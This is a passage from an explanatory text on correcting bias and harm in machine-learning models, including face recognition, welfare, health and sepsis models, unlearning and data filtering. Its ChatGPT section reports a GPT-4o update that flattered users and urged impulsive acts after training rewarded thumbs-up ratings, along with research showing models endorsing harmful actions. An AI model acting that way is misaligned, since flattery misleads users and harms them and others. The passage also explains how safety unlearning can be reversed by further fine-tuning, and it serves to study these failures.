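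The best-known before-and-after evidence comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, used photographs of members of parliament to test three commercial services that classify a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is Face++). The services did worst on darker-skinned women. In August 2018, a follow-up audit repeated the test with the same photographs and added two companies.

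| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and none of the improvements came with more errors elsewhere. Error on lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, stayed the same or fell by up to 0.3 percentage points. In the example with two rules, the large group lost accuracy. The absence of such a loss here suggests that the old models were some way short of the best achievable accuracy.

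It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from new data. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, and FAS attributes Microsoft's progress to more balanced datasets. But Microsoft said at the time that it had also improved the classifier, and no company published the make-up of its old or new data. The audit also cannot prove that being named caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017.

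A company could tune its model to the test. The companies did not have the photographs, but the first paper described them well enough for a company to rebuild the set. The measured error also depends on the confidence cut-off. IBM reported an error of only 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence.

### Face recognition in current tests

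Reducing the error rate in guessing gender doesn't guarantee fewer errors in face recognition, which compares pictures to decide whether they show the same person. False matches are the more dangerous mistake when police use the results. FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

The main public tests come from NIST, the American standards agency. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups remained in the September 2026 results for one-to-one matching, although the ranking of the best algorithms had changed. According to FAS's figures from March 2025, false matches among the ten best algorithms were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. In the most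 accurate algorithm, they were 358 times as common for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The largest ratios are unreliable because they compare small groups, but the averages are too large to dismiss. Missed matches differed much less between groups.

Searching a whole database for a face produces similar gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives one example in which false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women. The database can cause part of the gap, since a search is more likely to find a lookalike when the database holds more people of the same group. The test database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as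 Eastern European women, far too few to explain a 200-fold gap, and it held fewer West African women than Eastern European women.

Training data plausibly causes some of the differences in facial recognition accuracy between racial groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, algorithms developed in Asia had no dramatic gap between Asian and white faces in NIST's 2019 tests, whereas American ones did. But FAS also cites experiments in which balanced datasets did not produce equal accuracy, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results. Groups equal in number can still differ in other ways. In one dataset with equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the picture.

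An improved model also helps only after customers install it. In December 2025, the British government published a test of the facial recognition software that police use to search the Police National Database. At a lower accuracy setting, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The software dated from 2020. Its maker, Cognitec, had released several updates since then, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for the worst-affected group fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the Home Office but learned of the bias only a week before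 publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighing on Smart Check, a model the city developed from 2019 to decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the results of the city's tests. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on interviews with officials and critics.

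The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the labels reflected caseworkers' judgements. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

In a test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data in the direction Kamiran and Calders' formula prescribes. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among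 cases that had not deserved investigation.

Retraining with these weights almost eliminated the gap by nationality in the test. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications.

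| Who or what chose the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | The city made no correction for gender |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

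Lighthouse Reports can explain the excess investigations. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since dividing 1,600 applications into groups leaves few in each. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from the people in the old records, which the city had used to calculate the weights.

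Even in the tests, reweighting widened some gaps between groups. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The gap between Dutch applicants and others also grew on another measure of fairness, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. In the first model, this share was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for the others, so Dutch applicants were worse off on this measure even though they looked better off on the one the city had chosen. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality would not protect, for example, migrant women.

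These findings depend partly on trusting the city, because privacy law required it to run the analyses itself and share only totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The decision to stop also did not end the discrimination, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### When balanced data is not enough

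Amsterdam's weights balanced one characteristic but not others. Image datasets have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of what an image contains is unlabeled and so can't be balanced. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* by training a second model to guess a person's gender from the first model's output. They call the second model's success rate "leakage", where 50% is equivalent to random guessing.

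One of their datasets labels what a person is doing, such as cooking. In the original data, the second model guessed gender correctly from the true action labels 68% of the time. Wang and colleagues removed pictures until men and women appeared equally often with every action, which lowered this to 54%. But when the second model used the predictions of a model trained on the balanced pictures, it still guessed correctly 75% of the time, compared with 77% before balancing. Balancing also made the model trained on the pictures less accurate, because it discarded about 40% of them.

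Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of unlabelled details. Suppose men and women cook equally often in the balanced pictures, but children often appear in cooking scenes. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in general, it will then predict "cooking" too often for women. The researchers had more success when they changed the training objective to penalise the model for keeping information about gender. This reduced the excess leakage by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

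Adding examples of a group doesn't always make a model more accurate on that group either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if the fine-tuning data included none of them. They propose that balance matters when the original model's internal representations of the groups are very different. If the representations overlap, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. An owner could check how much they overlap before paying for new data.

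Tan and colleagues studied what happens when a hospital with too few patients of its own adds records from other hospitals to its training data. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one American hospital, added 1,000 from another, and repeated this across 12 hospitals. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others made predictions more accurate for white and Black patients but nearly always less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". A group's share of the new data, the number of its members, and their similarity to the hospital's own patients were all unreliable guides to choosing a source that would improve predictions.

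Each test used only 400 patients, so some of the changes for small groups may be noise. Still, a hospital that judged the new data by overall accuracy would miss the harm to the "Other" group. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining new data with recalibration, an output-space modification that adjusts the finished model's scores to match actual rates.

Choosing examples is even harder when the owner doesn't know which group each one belongs to. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this information. After training, it slightly alters every training example and finds those whose predictions flip. These tend to be examples that don't fit the model's usual shortcut, such as a water bird photographed on land, so the owner gives them more influence and trains the model again. On a standard bird-photo test, accuracy for the worst-off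 group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. That test has one obvious shortcut, the background, whereas loan applications may have many weak ones.

### Harm from collecting the data

People whose pictures or records are missing from the training data may not want to supply them. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to make face analysis more accurate across groups. IBM took the pictures from the photo site Flickr, where users had shared them under open licences without knowing that a company would use them for this purpose. The people in the photographs had often not agreed to the sharing or the use.

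In 2019 the New York Daily News reported on a Google project to improve face unlocking on its phones. Contract workers said they had been sent to find people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offer them $5 gift cards for a face scan. Some said their managers had told them to hide the purpose. Google suspended the work. The project was meant to fix a quality-of-service harm, but by the workers' account it exploited some of the poorest members of the group it was supposed to help.

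Fair payment and proper consent would answer that complaint, but not a second one about how the finished system is used. A phone that unlocks reliably benefits its owner. More accurate face recognition can spare a Black suspect a wrongful arrest, but it also makes people easier to track, as the Chinese government does with the Uyghur minority. Someone could reasonably contribute a picture to a system that unlocks phones but not to one that police or governments use to identify people.

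Collecting records can be intrusive too. In Amsterdam, an application had a training label only if someone had investigated the applicant, so collecting more examples of a small group would have meant investigating more of its members. The city partly avoided this in its early tests by having experts re-examine applications with no consequences for the applicants. Its advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates still opposed the project. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate, an objection that reweighting the data could not have addressed.

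## Correcting training labels, targets and feedback

Reweighting can close the lender's gap, but it leaves the 40 false entries in the records. A more direct repair is to correct the answers the model learns from and then retrain it. Those answers can be faulty in three ways, each needing a different remedy.

- Someone has recorded a training label wrongly. The lender's files list a default although the borrower repaid. The owner has to check the records.
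- The labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. A hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains its model on what patients cost. Every bill may be correct, so the owner has to choose a different target, meaning the quantity the model learns to predict.
- A feedback signal rewards the wrong behaviour. A chatbot learns to give answers that users like, and users like some answers that are bad for them. The owner has to change the signal or give it less influence.

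### The lender's corrected records

Suppose the lender compares its files with bank statements and finds all 40 borrowers in B whose repayments it had missed.

| Group and neighbourhood | Repaid, old records | Repaid, corrected records | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, North | 384 of 640 | 384 of 640 | 0.60 | Approve |
| A, South | 96 of 160 | 96 of 160 | 0.60 | Approve |
| B, North | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | Approve |
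| B, South | 64 of 160 | 96 of 160 | 0.60 | Approve |

The lender now approves everyone, and the gap disappears. Removing the group from the inputs makes no difference, because 60% of borrowers repaid in both the North (408 of 680) and the South (192 of 320). The price of a loan is also right, because everyone now pays A's break-even rate.

The model still can't distinguish good payers from bad ones, so 400 of the 1,000 loans will fail. Adding the verified payment record described earlier would let the model separate the two groups, and with corrected labels every good payer would score 1.00.

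Correcting only some of the errors may achieve nothing. If the model receives group membership as an input, the lender has to find 30 of the 40 errors before B's score reaches the threshold of 0.55. Without that input, 20 are enough, provided the lender finds the same share of them in each neighbourhood. The lender should also check A's files, because correcting mistaken defaults only in B's files would raise B's repayment rate even if A's files contained just as many mistakes.

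### Tests that repeat the fault

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training but took from the same source. Such a test would not reveal the lender's problem. The table compares the lender's original and repaired models, first on more records with the old errors and then on what borrowers actually did.

| Model | Correct decisions, by the faulty records | Correct decisions, by true repayment |
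|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 of 1,000 | 560 of 1,000 |
| Repaired | 560 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |

A lender that relied on the first column would reject the repair. A test measures only how well a model's outputs match the test labels, so when those labels contain errors, a model that has learned the same errors scores higher by repeating them.

The lender therefore needs to check a small sample of its records against another source. If it compared 50 randomly chosen defaults from B's records with bank statements, it could expect to find about 17 mistakes.

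### Outcomes that nobody observed

So far the lender could find the true answers because it had lent to people in B before. Suppose instead that it only has repayment records for applicants the original model approved. That model approved nobody in B, so there are no labels for B to correct. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Counting refused applicants as defaulters would give B a score of zero, and leaving them out would leave the model no data on B.

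A few approvals can also produce a misleading repayment rate. Suppose loan officers had overruled the model and approved 50 of B's 200 applicants, relying on impressions that are not in the files, and 45 of the 50 repaid. B's recorded repayment rate would be 90%. But only 75 of the other 150 would repay, or 50%, which is below the lender's threshold.

The lender could avoid this by approving applicants from B at random. Of 50 such borrowers, about 30 would repay. This 60% estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too wide to show that B is above the 55% threshold. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 370 loans, but B has fewer applicants than that. On loans of $1,000, the 20 defaults in the small trial would cost $5,000, before counting interest from those who repay. The lender would also have to fix the way it records repayments, or the trial would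 seem to confirm the 40% figure.

### Health cost as a stand-in for need

A well-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. Many use a risk score to decide which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full paper in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

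The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Judged by cost, the model was close to fair. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the hospital wanted to find need, which requires that patients with the same score R be equally ill whatever their race. If H is a measure of health, the condition is

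E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same model score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients' laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, as well as lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. A patient who can't get treatment costs little, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rate that patient as low-risk.

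To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new target would not achieve this, because the simulation used each patient's race and actual illnesses, and a model would have to predict the illnesses. To get a more realistic estimate, they trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

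| Target | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without race as an input or any fairness constraint. The doctors who made the final choice had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

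The model's developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This figure describes how ill people are at a given score, so it doesn't mean that 84% of the patients who had missed out would get a place. The count also leaves out conditions that no doctor has diagnosed, which are more common among people with poor access to care.

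The paper described a plan to put the improvements into a future version. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, which owns the developer, Optum, to show that the tool, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that cost was only one of many elements in the selection, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum does not appear to have announced that hospitals received the corrected target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which returns to the case, notes that such tools are often still designed to predict spending.

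A model's owner can compare possible targets before paying for a full rebuild. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which used the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify cost as the biased target. But someone has to propose the alternative targets first, and the hospital must already collect the data for each one.

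### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. The model's training target was flawed, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict cases that clinicians had already noticed.

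The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because treatment had begun. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this inflated the model's apparent performance in 77,582 hospital stays. They used the ranking measure described earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

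| Predictions counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before clinicians had also ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 |

The sepsis model did no better than guessing in the period when a warning would have been most useful. An earlier test at the same hospital found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

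In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, with a new target: Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic also changed the type of model and let each hospital train it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that this version dealt with earlier concerns, including the use of antibiotics as an input. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) still lists medication as an input.

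Wong and colleagues ran both versions side by side on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one 0.82 to 0.92, with an improvement at every site. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms remained common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

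This is good evidence that the new version is better, but Epic changed several things at once, so it isn't good evidence that the new target caused the improvement. The target also still depends on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is therefore recorded as not having it, and a model that missed the case is scored as correct. The lender has a similar problem with refused applicants, but a hospital can't solve it by leaving a random sample of patients untreated.

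Alerts can also affect the labels, because a doctor who sees one may order the tests that define a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at nine hospitals. The model scored 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis.

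According to Epic, 95 health organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the old one.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

A chatbot prompt rarely has a single correct answer to record as a training label, so developers use ratings instead. After initial training, they have the model answer many prompts, rate each answer with several reward signals, and adjust the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely.

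On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

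In a hypothetical example, two answers to a user's business plan receive scores from the main signal and from users, and each answer's total is a weighted average of these scores.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once users' ratings count for more than a third of the total training signal, training favours the flattering answer, even though the candid one still scores higher on the main signal.

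OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the flattery, so it was very unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

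Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights removes the fault completely, but it requires a sound earlier version and also discards any improvements from the update. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and decided that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the metrics are good.

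Later measurements suggest that flattery remains common, though training can reduce it. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone.

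The same study helps explain why approval can reward harm. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more sure that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. A click records how someone feels when they read an answer, but the damage comes later and may fall on someone else. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and says it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would catch advice that users come to regret, but it might miss dependence on the model if users enjoy it.

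### Whose judgement counts as correct

In April 2025 a few testers were right when users' ratings were misleading, which is an argument for giving experts more say. But a company's testers are few and may share blind spots. OpenAI wrote that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, and proposed offering several and seeking "democratic feedback". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many users complained that it was cold. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. Those users may have missed the flattery or had good reasons to prefer a friendlier tone, and their ratings alone can't show which.

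Experts also disagree about how to define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the condition has no "single, universally accepted definition". The choice of target for the extra-care programme also depends on what the programme is for. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies could reasonably predict avoidable costs, while one that wants to help the sickest patients would predict illness. Predicting avoidable costs would give Black patients 21.0% of the places, and predicting illness would give them 26.7%.

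In a commentary reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that discrimination can affect even loan repayment, which looks more objective because a borrower either repays or doesn't. For example, employers may refuse to hire disabled people, who then struggle to repay their loans. If only 40% of group B truly repaid because employers had treated its members unfairly, the lender's corrected records would show 40% and its model would refuse them all. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate how many would have repaid without the discrimination. The lender would still face the defaults that the discrimination causes, and someone would have to decide whether the lender, its other customers or the state should pay for them.

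## Removing training data and fine-tuning on corrected examples

A lender can correct a wrong training label because the right answer exists somewhere, such as in a bank statement. Other examples have to be removed because no label would make them acceptable to use. A photograph of child abuse does not belong in any dataset, and a company may have no right to use a picture it obtained without permission. After removing such examples, the owner still has to deal with a model that has already learned from them.

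### Why deleting a record leaves the model unchanged

Once trained, a model computes its outputs from its weights, without consulting its training data. The hypothetical lender's model gives group B a score of 0.40 because its training data recorded repayments by 80 of 200 borrowers. If the lender deleted all 200 borrowers' files, the model would still return 0.40.

If the lender had kept the two totals, it could remove one borrower exactly from a model this simple. Taking out one recorded default would give 80/199, or 0.402. A neural network keeps no such totals. Each example changed many weights slightly, and the size of each change depended on all the changes before it, so nobody can subtract one example's effect afterwards. The owner has three options.

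- Retraining from scratch without the examples guarantees that they have no influence. It can cost many millions of dollars for a large language model, and the new model may still learn the same thing from other examples.
- Approximate unlearning trains the existing model further, so that it behaves as if it had never seen the examples. It is much cheaper, but its success is hard to verify.
- Fine-tuning on examples of the wanted behaviour doesn't try to remove anything. It teaches the model to answer differently.

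Deleting faulty examples can also fix a model less effectively than correcting them, even with full retraining. The table shows what happens if the lender deletes its 40 false entries.

| Training records | Score for B, model that receives the group | Score in the North, model without the group | Score in the South, model without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.588 | 0.50 |
| 40 false entries deleted | 0.50 | 0.595 | 0.556 |
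| 40 false entries corrected | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Deleting the errors also removes 40 good payers from the records, leaving 80 good and 80 bad payers in B. A model that receives group membership as an input still refuses everyone in B, because the share of good payers there is 0.50, below the threshold of 0.55. A model without that input approves everyone, but by a small margin.

### How unlearning works and why knowledge returns

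Let F be the data to forget, R the data to retain, and λ a number that sets how much forgetting counts. The basic method looks for weights that minimise

(average loss on R) − λ × (average loss on F).

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting F badly, while the first term keeps its other predictions good. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. It is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 9.2 when p is 0.0001. Because the loss has no upper limit, training can keep raising the loss on F long after the model has stopped giving the forbidden answer, which damages related knowledge that depends on the same weights. RMU avoids this problem by pushing the model's activations for forbidden text towards random values while holding its activations for other text in place.

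Suppressed knowledge can return because unlearning may stop a model from using what it knows without removing the knowledge. If one part of a network holds a fact and a later part passes it on, blocking the later part raises the loss on F with a smaller change than removing the fact from the earlier part. A little further training can undo that block. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations for harmful text. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, with no harmful content, quickly made the method ineffective.

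This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. It also matters to an owner who makes a model unlearn something and later fine-tunes it for another purpose.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of picture links and captions that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it. LAION (2023) pointed out that the dataset's more than 5.85 billion entries were only links to pictures on the public web.

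In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after working with Stanford and two child-protection organisations. LAION had removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from the Stanford report, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

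None of this changed models developers had already trained. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The company Runway removed one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the sharing platform Hugging Face, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it.

The removed links made up about one in 2.5 million entries. The strongest reason for removing them is that the pictures record crimes, and every further copy harms the victims. Removal alone may not stop a generator from making new abuse images, because the model could combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

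### Orders to delete models

American regulators have made some companies destroy models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

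The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also involved discrimination. The company's face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC said false alarms were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had to delete the system's pictures and any algorithms derived from them, and could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

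An order of this kind takes away what the company gained from the data. Approximate unlearning can't guarantee that. The order doesn't produce a better model, so a company that wants one has to start again with lawful data. For a large language model, that could be a severe penalty for a few unlawful files.

### Filtering dangerous material before training

A developer who is going to train from scratch anyway can remove harmful material from the training data first. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026, including the one by O'Brien and colleagues, compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's language models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *No Safe Dose*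 (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences and that biologists use to predict the effects of mutations.

| Experiment | Material removed | Effect on the target | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
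| Chen, Tucker and colleagues | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Correct answers fell from 33.7% to 30.8%; guessing scores 25% | No significant loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | Fell to chance on questions without listed options | No loss observed outside biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | Near chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology |
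| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe images, 1.2% of the data | Unsafe pictures fell from 20.6% to 16.6%, mostly on prompts written to provoke them | No measurable loss of picture quality |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins from viruses | Worse predictions for viral proteins, especially in large models | Almost none |

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each. Their filter searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". Of their two designs, the one that needed less computation removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the other, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

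Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, so they could keep the rest of a useful document that had one medical sentence. For their largest model, this reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000 would, compared with a factor of about 30 when they removed whole documents. But removing a subject to prevent misuse may also leave people who have good uses for it with a model that gives nonsensical answers. When asked about health, one filtered model called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer.

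Filters also make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists expense, the web's many languages and cultural bias in deciding what is harmful among the difficulties of filtering. One of Chen, Tucker and colleagues' classifiers did best on artificial test documents, but adding it to their filter slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons, perhaps because real documents differ from artificial ones.

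Outsiders know little about commercial practice because companies rarely publish the details. OpenAI did say it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports.

### How long filtering lasts

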